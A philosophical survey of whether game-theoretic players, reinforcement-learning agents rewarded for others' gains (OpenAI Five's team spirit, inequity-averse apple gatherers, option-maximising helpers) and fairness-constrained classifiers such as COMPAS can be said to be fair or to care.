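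Whether a population evolves equal sharing depends on its starting mix of players. If 40 per cent are modest, 10 per cent fair and 50 per cent greedy, the fair players earn 2.5, below the population average of 2.85, and they disappear. According to Volkov, most starting points lead to equal sharing, but Levy stresses in *Game Theory, Indirect Modeling and the Origins of Morality* that unequal outcomes are still quite likely when players meet at random.

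Skyrms's remedy was to let players meet their own type more often than they would by chance. If players met only their own type, fair players would earn 5, modest players 3 and greedy players nothing. Levy reports that with enough of this correlation, fair demands take over from any starting point that includes them. Correlation has the same effect here as cloning has in the robot experiment, where sharers prospered because the robots around them also shared. In a later model by Skyrms and J. McKenzie Alexander, correlation arose without anyone building it in. They placed 10,000 players on a grid, where each played its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. A small cluster of fair players was enough to convert the rest, and more than 99 per cent of the starting arrangements they tried ended in equal sharing.

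These results depend on who meets whom. In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) point out that people often choose their partners. A greedy player who could choose would look for modest partners and avoid other greedy ones, which they suspect would make the unequal mix easier to reach. They also doubt that early humans often faced situations where both sides had to make demands at once and lost everything if the demands clashed.

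### Behaving as if fair

Even a perfectly realistic model of this kind might explain the wrong thing. D'Arms (2000), in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?*, complains that people who give evolutionary explanations of morality tend to say very little about what morality is. Skyrms's models may explain behavioural altruism, or behaviour that happens to be fair, but morality also seems to involve guilt, blame and a readiness to punish, and the models contain none of these. According to Volkov, D'Arms thinks this omission makes the models incomplete and also counts against them. People do feel guilty, but guilt would have no purpose if they had come to demand half only because greedy demands got them less cake. A greedy person would need only to notice how much she was losing. Kitcher similarly objects that the models leave out the moral concepts people apply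 to one another and their attitudes to those who break the rules.

Alexander went further. In the models he discussed, payoffs alone determine whether a strategy spreads, so labelling a strategy "punish" makes no difference to the calculation. The same equations would describe the zombie world mentioned earlier, whose inhabitants follow rules out of expedience, as well as they describe ours, so they cannot explain how the two worlds differ. (These inhabitants lack moral motives, whereas the "moral zombies" of the philosopher Carissa Véliz lack experience.) Alexander concluded that adding more psychology to the models would not help, because anyone could still read the additions as parts of a complicated strategy.

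Barrett and colleagues suggest that someone might demand half of the cake because she mistakenly thinks that a player much like herself will do whatever she does. Half would then seem the most she could safely demand, and her choice would have nothing to do with ethics. An experimenter who recorded only that choice would still count her as fair.

How much the objection matters depends partly on one's view of moral motivation. Internalists hold that a population without moral motives makes no moral judgments, so for them a model that omits motives leaves out something essential. Externalists can give the objection less weight, but they would still want an explanation of why people so often act on what they judge right, and the early models do not provide one.

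### Evolving a dislike of inequality

A modeller can respond by letting selection act on what players want, instead of on fixed demands. In Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, the players divide ten units by demanding 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Selfish players value only their own share. Fair-minded players also dislike a gap between the two shares, whichever side it favours:

value = own share − 0.25 × gap between the shares

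A fair-minded player who gets 7.5 while her partner gets 2.5 therefore values the result at 6.25, and would value it at 1.25 if the shares were reversed. Each pair plays 50 rounds. The players start with random guesses about each other, learn from experience, and always make the demand whose outcome they expect to value most. A type then spreads according to how much cake its members collect, regardless of how satisfied they are.

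In Torsell's simulations, the average amounts collected over 50 rounds were:

| | Against a selfish partner | Against a fair-minded partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish player | 228 | 223 |
| Fair-minded player | 236 | 234 |

Fair-minded players do better than selfish ones against either type of opponent, and mathematical results on this kind of selection imply that they will eventually replace the selfish players. In further simulations with populations of 200, they did so in 990 of 1,000 runs. They succeed partly because two fair-minded players usually settle on a stable division after about three rounds, whereas two selfish players take about six and waste cake on clashing demands until then. Fair-minded players are also slower to accept a small share. When a mixed pair settles on an unequal division, the fair-minded player is more than three times as likely as the selfish one to get the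 larger part.

This helps explain why people really share, because the players' preferences cause their demands and selection acts on those preferences. Torsell cautions that the populations contain only two types and play only one game, and that a dislike of inequality might be a handicap in other games. The preference is also weaker than the label "fair-minded" suggests. A player of this type values taking 7.5 at 6.25 and an equal split at 5, so she will demand the larger share whenever she is confident that her partner will give way.

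### Volkov's reply and a model of anger

In a 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, Volkov replies that if critics think people "really" punish and the players in a model do not, they should explain what real punishing involves. Volkov separates three things that "morality" might cover: behaviour, feelings, and the motivational pull that makes a moral person more likely to act in certain ways. The early models included only behaviour. Volkov sets feelings aside and argues that a model can also include the pull. If emotionists are right that moral concepts are tied to emotions, and psychologists are right to define emotions by their triggers and effects, a modeller who gives agents a state of that kind has supplied what the critics said was missing.

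To show how this might work, Volkov built a small model of anger. It has 200 agents in a network, each initially linked to six neighbours. The agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 each, and if both defect, they get 2 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1.

Unemotional agents receive these payoffs and tend to switch to whichever strategy is doing better around them. Emotional agents lose some additional payoff when a partner defects. If they were cooperating, they may then punish the defector, and more vengeful agents are more likely to do so. Punishing lowers their own payoff and harms the defector, but it also brings them satisfaction, which the model counts as payoff. Emotional agents switch to defecting only if the gain is larger than their aversion to defecting. Agents can also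 change type, though less often than they change strategy, by comparing how well emotional and unemotional neighbours are doing.

Volkov reports two results, each from 100 runs of 10,000 rounds:

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when a partner defects, and aversion to defecting | 1 | 0.1 |
| Satisfaction from punishing | 2 | 1.5 |
| Cost of punishing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm to the punished defector | 2 | 2 |
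| Outcome | Emotional and unemotional cooperators coexist | Emotional defectors survive alongside emotional cooperators |

In both settings, punishment reduces the payoff for betraying an emotional cooperator from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 the defector could have earned by cooperating. This gives other agents a reason to cooperate with those who get angry. In the second setting, emotional agents have so little aversion to defecting that some defect anyway.

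Volkov's classification of these outcomes matters more than the outcomes themselves. Under the emotionist definition, the population in the second setting is fully moral because all its members have the emotion, even though some defect. The population of cooperators in the first setting is only partly moral because some members cooperate without the emotion. An earlier model would have ranked the two populations the other way round. The new model can also distinguish an angry agent who decides not to punish from one without anger, even when they make the same moves.

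One could extend Alexander's objection and say that the "emotional" agents are also expedient and merely follow a more complicated rule, as a psychopath might after learning to imitate indignation. Volkov accepts that this reading is always possible, but thinks it becomes less plausible as a model becomes more realistic. If an agent's state responded to its history and its neighbours as human anger does, and competed with its other motives in the same way, a description that avoided the word "anger" would have to be so elaborate that it might amount to a description of anger.

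That is a good reply to the claim that no model could ever include moral motivation, but it does little to show that Volkov's model includes it. The model's agents respond to payoffs, and "anger" adds and subtracts a few points. A player who gets two points for revenge and then seeks points is very easy to read as expedient. Volkov calls the model "woefully bad" as a serious account of anger, since angry agents cannot warn others that they will punish, and leaves open whether its results would hold under different settings. Selection raises another problem. Volkov gives the emotional agents a single set of payoffs that includes the satisfaction of revenge. If agents compare these payoffs when they change type, anger spreads partly because the modeller has decided that it feels rewarding. Separating what players value from what they materially gain, as Torsell does, would remove this problem.

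The model's anger also lacks much of what makes human anger moral. An agent responds only when a partner defects against it, never when somebody betrays a third party. It cannot distinguish a deliberate betrayal from a mistake. A person who is angry about a wrong usually calms down on learning that it was an accident, while a person who just hates losing may not, and the model does not represent that difference. The model leaves out guilt, although Volkov plans to add more emotions one at a time.

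In the paper, Volkov aims to explain how human morality could have evolved and does not claim that the simulated agents are moral. A good enough model would represent agents that have anger, but that does not settle whether a computer running it would contain anger. Functionalists are more likely than most to think it would.

### The four questions

The robots' sharing involves a loss that the chess program's sacrifices did not. A robot that shares an item gets c fewer points than it would have got by keeping it, and no later gain has to follow. But the points are used by the algorithm to select genomes, and the robot itself has no goal of scoring them. As with the worker bee, the loss disappears if one counts copies of the genome instead of the robot's own score, because sharing among close relatives leaves more copies. The other robots gain points, but it is doubtful that they have interests.

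The others' gains are not the robot's reason for sharing. Its sensors can detect a nearby robot, but not how much food that robot has collected or whether it is a clone. The researchers ensured this by giving all the robots the same body and no memory. A robot that evolved among clones would share with strangers too, even though doing so would put its own genome at a disadvantage. The benefit to relatives explains why selection preserved the genome, but nothing in the robot responds to that benefit. (An engineer could instead include other agents' gains in the reward from which a program learns.) This lack of response is a stronger objection than the fact that the behaviour evolved, since human kindness evolved too. The robot has even less capacity to judge that sharing is right, as its network only turns six sensor readings into two wheel speeds and an allocation of points.

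In Divide-the-Cake, the difficulty begins with the other party's claim. Levy notes that the cake is a windfall. Neither player baked it, owns it or is hungrier than the other, so the game excludes most of what people argue about when they divide things. Barrett and colleagues add that many people would reject an equal split if one person had invested more in the resource or would benefit more from it. A player with a fixed demand of five would still demand half. Such a player might give up two slices by demanding five from a modest partner instead of seven, but it doesn't take the partner's claim into account.

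Torsell's fair-minded players take the other player's share into account, which brings them closer to having the other player as their reason for acting. But they care about the gap between the shares, not the other player's good. Given a choice between 2.5 units each and an outcome in which she still gets 2.5 but her partner gets 7.5, a fair-minded player prefers the first, although it leaves her partner much worse off and gains her nothing. This might be respect for a claim to equal treatment, but the model contains only a preference, and a player can prefer equal shares without thinking that unequal ones are wrong.

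Whether punishing leaves Volkov's angry agents worse off depends on whether one counts satisfaction. In the first setting, a betrayed agent finishes with 1.5 points if it punishes and none if it doesn't, so it gains by its own payoffs. Without the satisfaction, it has lost half a point to harm someone. Others may benefit if the defector behaves better afterwards, but the agent punishes only in response to its own injury. Emotionists and their opponents disagree about whether the agent judges the defector to have done wrong. The simplest kind of emotionist, who holds that a moral judgment is just an emotional state, can say that a full functional copy of anger at unfairness would be a moral judgment, if a functional copy of an emotion is an emotion. Sparks's test would also require the agent to be able to ask whether its revenge was right, and to stop if it decided it wasn't.

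## Learning agents rewarded for other agents' gains

An engineer can build an agent that responds to others' gains, which the evolved robots did not do, by making its reward depend partly on what happens to other agents.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, such as the part of a map around it, and its policy, usually a neural network, gives a probability for each possible action. It takes an action and receives a reward, a number that the designer's reward function calculates from what happened. The agent is trained to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. During training, an algorithm compares how well things went after an action with how well a second network had predicted they would go. It makes the action more likely in similar situations if things went better than predicted,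 and less likely if they went worse. If the reward function counts another agent's gain, training will tend to make actions that help that agent more likely, without the designer having to specify those actions.

### Team spirit

OpenAI Five, a system built by the company OpenAI, plays the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. In April 2019 it beat the world champions. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. Some rewards went to the whole team, such as 5 points each for a win. Others went only to the hero concerned, which earned 0.006 points for each unit of gold and lost a point when it died. The designers blended each hero's reward with the team's average, using a weight they called team spirit:

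final reward = (1 − team spirit) × own reward + team spirit × team's average reward

If one agent earns 10 and its only teammate earns 0, the average is 5, and they receive:

| Team spirit | Agent that earned 10 | Agent that earned 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |

The formula also determines when a sacrifice pays. Suppose a hero can give up c points so that a teammate gains b. In a team of n heroes with team spirit τ, the helper's final reward rises when

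b × τ ÷ (n × (1 − τ) + τ) > c

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with a fraction set by the designers in place of relatedness. In a team of five with a team spirit of 0.5, helping a teammate increases the helper's reward only if the teammate gains more than six times what the helper loses. With a team spirit of 1, the teammate only has to gain more than the helper loses, and with a team spirit of 0, no gain to the teammate makes up for the helper's loss.

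Berner and colleagues ultimately wanted a weight of 1 because they cared about the whole team's success. But a hero that shares in everything its teammates earn receives many rewards it did nothing to produce, which makes it harder for the algorithm to identify which of the hero's actions were useful. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), the designers started with a lower weight and raised it during training. They also subtracted the opposing team's average reward from each hero's reward.

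### Guilt and envy among apple gatherers

At a team spirit of 1, only the total matters, and it makes no difference who earned it. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, instead gave agents a dislike of inequality, using a formula by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. For agent i in a group of N, it is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α ÷ (N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β ÷ (N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

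Here r is what an agent earns, and each sum runs over all the other agents. α sets the penalty for earning less than others, which Hughes and colleagues compare to envy, and β sets the penalty for earning more, which they compare to guilt. Their strongest results came with α at 5 and β at 0.05. With those values, if one of two agents earns 10 and the other earns 0, the first has a utility of 9.5 and the second has a utility of −50. Torsell's fair-minded players followed the same formula with α and β both at 0.25.

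Agents in a video game earn rewards at different times, so the researchers compared running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less. They let every agent see everyone's total.

Five agents played two games in which they earned a point for each apple they ate. In Cleanup, apples stop growing when waste fills a river, and an agent that cleans the river earns nothing for it. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and never grow back in a patch the agents have stripped bare. In both games, agents can fine one another; the agent imposing the fine loses 1 point and its target loses 50. Ordinary selfish learners did badly in both games.

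Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in groups of five guilty agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group ate many more apples. Envy did not help there, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could preserve the apples by fining agents that took too many. The fines also destroyed much of the group's gains. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

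Hughes and colleagues think these penalties help mainly because of their timing. An agent that neglects the river benefits at once, while the harm comes much later, and learning algorithms are poor at connecting the two. The guilt penalty applies as soon as the agent earns more than the others. When the researchers delayed the penalty, it no longer helped.

They also tested giving directly in a two-player game called Dictate apples, where one agent starts with all the apples and can press a button that sends its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents never pressed it, but guilty agents often did, even though this could only reduce the number of apples they ate. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer agent's apples, even though they gained no apples by doing so.

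### Later tests of inequality aversion

The agents in these experiments mostly had the same opportunities, so an agent that earned more had usually contributed less. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how the formula can fail when opportunities differ. Its example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a previous conviction adds five years to the second prisoner's sentence whatever happens. If both cooperate, the first gets one year and the second gets six. If only the second defects, the first gets three years and the second gets five. Defecting therefore saves the second prisoner a year and narrows the gap between their sentences from five years to two, so envy gives him an extra reason to defect.

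Their remedy is to measure each agent's result against its own best and worst possible results. When both prisoners cooperate, each is two thirds of the way up his own range, so there is no gap. They also propose giving agents with more influence a stronger social term, and relying on local feedback instead of information about everyone. They report that agents with these changes learned to cooperate faster in unequal games than agents using existing methods. However, after the rescaling, the extra five years no longer count as a disadvantage. Whether that is fair depends on whether the second prisoner deserves them, which the formula doesn't take into account.

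In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) tested the agents designed by Hughes and colleagues with a different learning algorithm. In a version of Harvest with seven agents, the agents either almost stopped gathering apples or fired at one another, and did worse than selfish learners. In Cleanup, a strong penalty for being ahead made them stop eating. The researchers think exact knowledge of others' rewards was part of the problem, because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples too. The settings differed from those of 2018, so this is not a strict replication, but it suggests that the original success depended heavily on details of the setup.

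Mohamed and colleagues also object that people can't see how rewarding an experience is for someone else. Their agents learn to predict their own rewards, then use those predictions to estimate, from what they see happening to another agent, what they would have earned in its place. Psychologists distinguish between working out how someone is doing and being moved to help. This method provides only the first, so the designers still supply the motivation to help by choosing a formula and its weights, which they tuned for each game.

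In Cleanup, five of these agents disliked inequality and also considered the others' future prospects. Each took about a fifth of the apples and did about a fifth of the cleaning. They produced about 12 per cent fewer apples than a purely benevolent group, whose members gained from the others' average reward and could see it exactly. The benevolent group produced 1,530 apples, but its poorest member earned nothing and its two poorest did 96 per cent of the cleaning. However, cooperation based on inequality aversion collapsed when agents could see only part of the map.

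### Helping without knowing the goal

An agent that judges others by its own rewards will misjudge those that value different things. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, avoid this problem by having a helper increase the options of another agent, called the leader. More options are useful for most goals, so the helper doesn't need to know the leader's goal.

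The simplest measure of the leader's options is the number of different states it can reach within a set number of steps. A cheaper measure looks only at its next move and uses entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible move. A leader equally likely to make any of four moves scores 2. A leader that makes one move 97 per cent of the time and each of the other three 1 per cent of the time scores about 0.24. The researchers assume that the leader usually prefers better moves, so a high score suggests that it has several good ones. But a leader with a single clear aim may score low even if nothing obstructs it.

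In one test, the leader could reach an apple only through a door, which stayed open while the helper stood on a switch. Helpers that looked far enough ahead learned to stand on the switch. In another test, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The helper received no reward for apples, yet the leader collected about as many apples as with a helper that shared its reward. In a game of tag, three helpers learned to shield the leader from its pursuers. For the last two tests, the researchers calculated the leader's options directly from its policy, so the helpers did not have to work them out by watching the leader.

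The method also failed for some helpers that looked only a short way ahead. When the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, these helpers blocked the entrance. The corridor offered the leader few options, so keeping the leader out raised the helper's reward, even though the leader wanted the apple inside. Looking further ahead prevented this, but the case shows that giving an agent more options does not always make it better off.

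### How close this comes to care

Whether these agents give anything up again depends on what one counts. A guilty agent that sends away its apples loses apples but escapes a penalty. It is more informative to say that the agent gives up apples because its reward includes something besides apples than to count only its full reward. If only the full reward counts, successful training never teaches an agent to make a sacrifice. A psychological egoist could use the same accounting to deny that Pam sacrificed anything by rescuing Jim, because she would have felt worse if she had left him. Franzmeyer's helpers give up little or nothing even if one counts only rewards that don't come from helping, because they have almost no such rewards.

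The other parties are simulated agents, which probably have no interests, and OpenAI Five's heroes are copies of one network. But the same kinds of reward could be used when the other party is a person, and Franzmeyer and colleagues hope their method will eventually help people.

These agents differ from the chess program and the robots mainly in why they behave as they do. A change in another agent's gains changes the learning agent's reward, and so what it learns to do. This is closer to care, although each formula captures something different. With team spirit, a teammate's gain counts directly. The envy and guilt terms depend on the gap between the agents' gains, which an agent can close by making the richer one poorer. The helper is rewarded when the leader has more options, even if those options do the leader no good.

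A trained agent may also act without regard to others' gains, even if its reward included them. Mohamed and colleagues use estimates of others' rewards only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its observations alone. An agent might therefore have learned simply to clean whenever the river is dirty. One could test this by making the other agents unable to eat apples and checking whether it still cleaned. If it did, the others' gains would explain how it learned to clean but would not be its reason for cleaning now.

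These agents' reward functions rank outcomes, but nothing in the agents' design lets them evaluate whether that ranking is good. None of them therefore judges that helping is right.

### The adjustable number

A critic can object that the designer is the one who cares, and the agent only maximises a number. If the designers had set team spirit to −0.5, the agents that earned 10 and 0 would have received 12.5 and −2.5. Each point earned by one agent would then reduce the other's reward by a quarter of a point, and the same algorithm would teach them to hinder each other. A negative β would similarly reward an agent for being ahead, and reversing the sign of the helper's reward would teach it to trap the leader. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), McKee, Gemp and colleagues gave agents in the same population different preferences about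 how rewards should be distributed, and the agents' behaviour varied accordingly. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a range of such preferences in people, from competitive to altruistic, and a similar setting for learning agents. An agent does not resist being switched from one preference to another.

The usual reply is that people did not choose their concern for others either. That concern may have evolved, and Hughes and colleagues note that people's dislike of being better off than others varies between cultures. Economists also describe human altruism with the same kind of number. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (Hashidate, 2026) models it as a weight on another person's payoff and assumes that the weight is never negative, to rule out spite. A designer also doesn't have to choose an agent's weights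 by hand. Demir and colleagues note that some researchers have let social preferences evolve.

This reply works against the claim that a motive someone else installed cannot be real care, but it is a weaker answer to the point about resistance. A mother who learned that a drug would make her enjoy her son's suffering would refuse to take it, because she cares about him now. But the agents have no information about their weights and no way to protect them, so their failure to resist is weak evidence of what they would do if they could. Real care may also not require the ability to resist, since a small child can love her mother without being able to foresee or prevent a brain injury that would end her affection.

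The lack of resistance is therefore a better reason to deny that these agents are moral agents than to deny that they care. A stronger reason to doubt that they care is that their concern is so narrow. A child who loves her mother responds when her mother is hurt, tired or sad, whereas the guilty agent's concern for its companions covers only how far their running totals of apples fall below its own.

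## Systems that optimise fairness metrics

The agents in the apple games could help or harm only other simulated agents, but a bank's classifier affects whether people get loans. The bank's engineers can make it treat groups of applicants alike by requiring its decisions to satisfy a fairness metric, a statistical condition such as equal error rates. However, several popular metrics conflict, so someone has to choose between them. A bank can also satisfy some of them while trying to keep out a particular group.

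### Four outcomes

A risk classifier takes in facts about a person, such as income and past payments, and produces a score. For a loan, the score might be the estimated probability of default, and the bank might refuse everyone above some threshold. Engineers test such a classifier on past borrowers whose repayment record they know. Each case then falls into one of four boxes:

| | Would repay | Would default |
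|---|---|---|
| Bank lends | True negative | False negative |
| Bank refuses | False positive | True positive |

"Positive" here means that the classifier flagged the applicant as high risk, so the bank refuses the loan. The false-positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay but are refused, and the true-positive rate is the share of would-be defaulters who are refused. The predictive value of a refusal is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. A group's base rate is the share of all its members who would default.

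Most of the well-known metrics compare these quantities between groups:

| Metric | What must be equal between groups |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants refused |
| Equal error rates | The false-positive rate and the false-negative rate |
| Calibration | The default rate among people with the same score |
| Equal predictive value | The default rate among people the bank refuses |

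In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro object to demographic parity on two grounds. A bank could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it refused the same share of each. And if the groups repay at different rates, even a classifier that never made a mistake would violate it. They instead propose "equalized odds", which requires the same error rates in every group, and a weaker condition, "equal opportunity", which requires only that people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group.

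*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that hiding group membership from a classifier can lead to unfair decisions. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend, gave men and women scores from 1 to 10 without regard to sex. In Broward County, Florida, more than 60 per cent of men with a score of 7 reoffended, but fewer than half of the women with that score did. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who relied on the scores would therefore have detained some women while releasing men who were more likely to reoffend.

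### Getting a metric into a classifier

Engineers can build a metric into training as a constraint. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, look for the classifier with the fewest errors among those that keep the gap between groups below a chosen limit. They then turn the constraint into a penalty. With a single gap, the quantity to minimise is

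error rate + λ × (gap − allowed gap)

Suppose the designers set the allowed gap in false-positive rates to zero, so that the total to be minimised is the error rate plus λ times the whole gap. One classifier misclassifies 10 per cent of applicants and has a gap of 8 percentage points. Another misclassifies 12 per cent and has a gap of 1 point. If λ is 0, the first has the lower total, 0.10 against 0.12. If λ is 0.5, the second has the lower total, 0.125 against 0.14.

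This works much like the penalty for inequality in the apple gatherers' rewards, except that an algorithm adjusts the weight instead of the designers fixing it. The algorithm trains a classifier on past cases, each with a cost for either decision. If the classifier refuses too many good borrowers from one group, the algorithm raises the cost of refusing such borrowers and trains again. After many rounds it has a collection of classifiers, and it picks one at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the learning program inside this loop, which receives only cases and costs, needs no information about the fairness definition or about which groups the law protects.

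Hardt and colleagues adjust a trained classifier's thresholds without retraining it. If a bank wrongly refuses 20 per cent of good borrowers in one group and 5 per cent in another, it can make the first group's threshold easier to meet, the second's harder, or both, until the rates match. Equalising the rates of wrongful approval as well is harder and may require chance. A group then has two thresholds, and the bank uses something like a coin toss to decide on applicants whose scores fall between them. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) examines the moral implications of using separate thresholds for each group and of deciding by chance. The coin toss seems especially hard to defend to a refused applicant, since someone in the same group with the same score may get the loan.

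Separate thresholds also arise outside this method. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) examines decisions about which defendants to detain before trial. It assumes that policymakers want to prevent violent crime but also weigh the cost of detention. Among all rules that satisfy demographic parity or equal false-positive rates, the best by this standard generally sets a different threshold for each group. For example, it might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. Without a fairness condition, the best rule applies one threshold to everybody. So a court that wants equal error rates will usually have to give up applying the same standard to every individual, which is also a kind of fairness.

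### The conflict in numbers

Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B would default. Few real banks face rates this high, but they make the arithmetic easy. In both groups, the bank's classifier refuses 80 per cent of the people who would default, and 80 per cent of the people it refuses would have defaulted.

| | Group A | Group B |
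|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 160 |
| Would default, given a loan | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay, given a loan | 400 | 760 |
| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Predictive value of a refusal | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A good borrower from group A is four times as likely to be wrongly refused as one from group B. No engineer could remove this difference while keeping the other figures equal across the groups. If the bank refuses 400 defaulters from group A and they make up 80 per cent of the group's refusals, it must also refuse 100 of the group's 500 good borrowers, or 20 per cent. The same calculation for group B gives 40 out of 800, or 5 per cent.

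Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, states the general relationship:

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

A classifier's false-positive rate (FPR) depends on the base rate (p), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false-negative rate (FNR): FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR). If PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 for both groups, but p is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B, the false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. When p differs between groups and PPV is the same, at least one of the error rates must also differ, unless the classifier is perfect.

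The bank can choose which measure differs between the groups. It could raise group B's false-positive rate to 20 per cent while still catching 80 per cent of that group's defaulters. It would then refuse 160 good borrowers along with 160 defaulters, so only half of its refusals in group B would be correct, compared with 80 per cent in group A. Or it could keep the predictive value at 80 per cent and lower group A's false-positive rate to 5 per cent, but it would then catch only 100 of group A's 500 defaulters. If the bank instead sought demographic parity by refusing 350 people from each group, at least 150 of those refused from group B would have repaid, because the group contains only 200 defaulters.

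### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 this conflict became public in a dispute about race. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), written for the news organisation ProPublica, compared defendants' risk scores in Broward County with whether they reoffended in the next two years. The program predicted correctly for 59 per cent of white defendants and 63 per cent of black defendants, but it more often overestimated the risk of black defendants and underestimated that of white ones. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white ones as low risk.

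In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, rejected the finding of racial bias. According to Chouldechova, the company showed that a high-risk rating had about the same predictive value for both groups, and other critics showed that the scores were calibrated. Some critics also thought the journalists had set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at the higher cutoff.

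Both sides' statistics were broadly right. In Chouldechova's data, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the program had had equal predictive value and equal false-negative rates for both groups, those base rates would have made the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. The actual ratio was closer to 2, mainly because the program missed a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

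*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent, although it hardly affected the error rates. A deeper problem is that the data record arrests rather than crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest black and white people at different rates for the same minor offences. Part of the gap in base rates may therefore come from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups may still exaggerate how often black defendants commit crimes.

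In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result about scores, which applies before anyone sets a threshold. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, people who would reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people who would not. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same base rate, and even meeting them approximately requires something close to one of those two cases. The proof holds for any way of producing the scores, so it applies to a panel of judges as much as to a program and can't show that machines are worse at fairness than people.

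The theorem is easy to overstate, because calibrated scores can sometimes produce equal error rates at a single threshold for everyone. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) found conditions under which this is possible, and report removing the error gap in COMPAS this way. In the loan example, suppose the bank gives 500 people in group A a score of 80 per cent, and 400 of them would default. It gives the other 500 a score of 20 per cent, and 100 of them would default. In group B, it gives 320 people a score of 50 per cent, and 160 of them would default. It gives the other 680 a score of about 6 per cent, and 40 of them would default. Every score is accurate, and a threshold of 40 per cent produces a false-positive rate of 20 per cent and a true-positive rate of 80 per cent in both groups. But 80 per cent of the people refused in group A would default, compared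 with 50 per cent in group B, so the groups now differ in predictive value, as Chouldechova's formula requires.

### Choosing a metric

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute have a reasonable argument. A defendant who would not reoffend can complain that she is more likely to be jailed than a similar person of another race, although she has done nothing to deserve it. Northpointe's defenders can answer that a judge needs a high-risk rating to mean the same thing for everybody. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that otherwise the judge has a reason to treat people with the same rating differently according to race.

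Corbett-Davies and Goel doubt that equal error rates are a good goal. In one hypothetical case, prosecutors begin to charge many black people with minor drug offences, and courts release the new defendants before trial because few are likely to commit violence. If courts had wrongly detained 100 of 500 harmless black defendants and the policy adds 500 more harmless people, the false-positive rate falls from 20 to 10 per cent, even though the same 100 people are in jail and 500 others have been arrested. A program can also close the gap in error rates between groups by becoming less accurate. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel equalised false-positive rates by discarding information about black defendants until the predictions for them were barely better than guessing.

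They prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and treat equally risky people alike, but they allow exceptions. For example, a lender might set different standards for different groups to change the long-run distribution of wealth. Making the scores more accurate will not settle whether that reason is good enough, because that is a question about justice.

*Fairness vs Performance* (2026) argues that the usual fairness metrics assume a favourable decision is equally good for everyone who receives it. This is often false for loans. A loan may help one borrower start a business and leave another, who cannot repay it, with fees and a ruined credit record. Demographic parity counts both as approvals, so a bank could satisfy it by approving loans that will harm borrowers in one group.

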